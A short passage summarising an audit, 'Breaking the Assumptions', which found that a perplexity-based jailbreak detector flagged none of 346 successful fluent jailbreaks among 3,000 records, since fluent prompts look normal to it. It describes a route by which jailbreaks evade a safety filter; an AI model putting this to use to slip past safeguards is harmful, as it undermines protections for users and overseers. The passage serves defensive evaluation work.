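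*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit of jailbreak defences, tested a perplexity detector only on fluent jailbreaks, which rely on the meaning of the request. An attacker using them doesn't need to know the filter exists, because the prompts already look normal. Across 3,000 records and five thresholds, the detector flagged nothing, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. The audit calls this a failure of deployment, not of design, because the detector does work on the gibberish it was built to catch.
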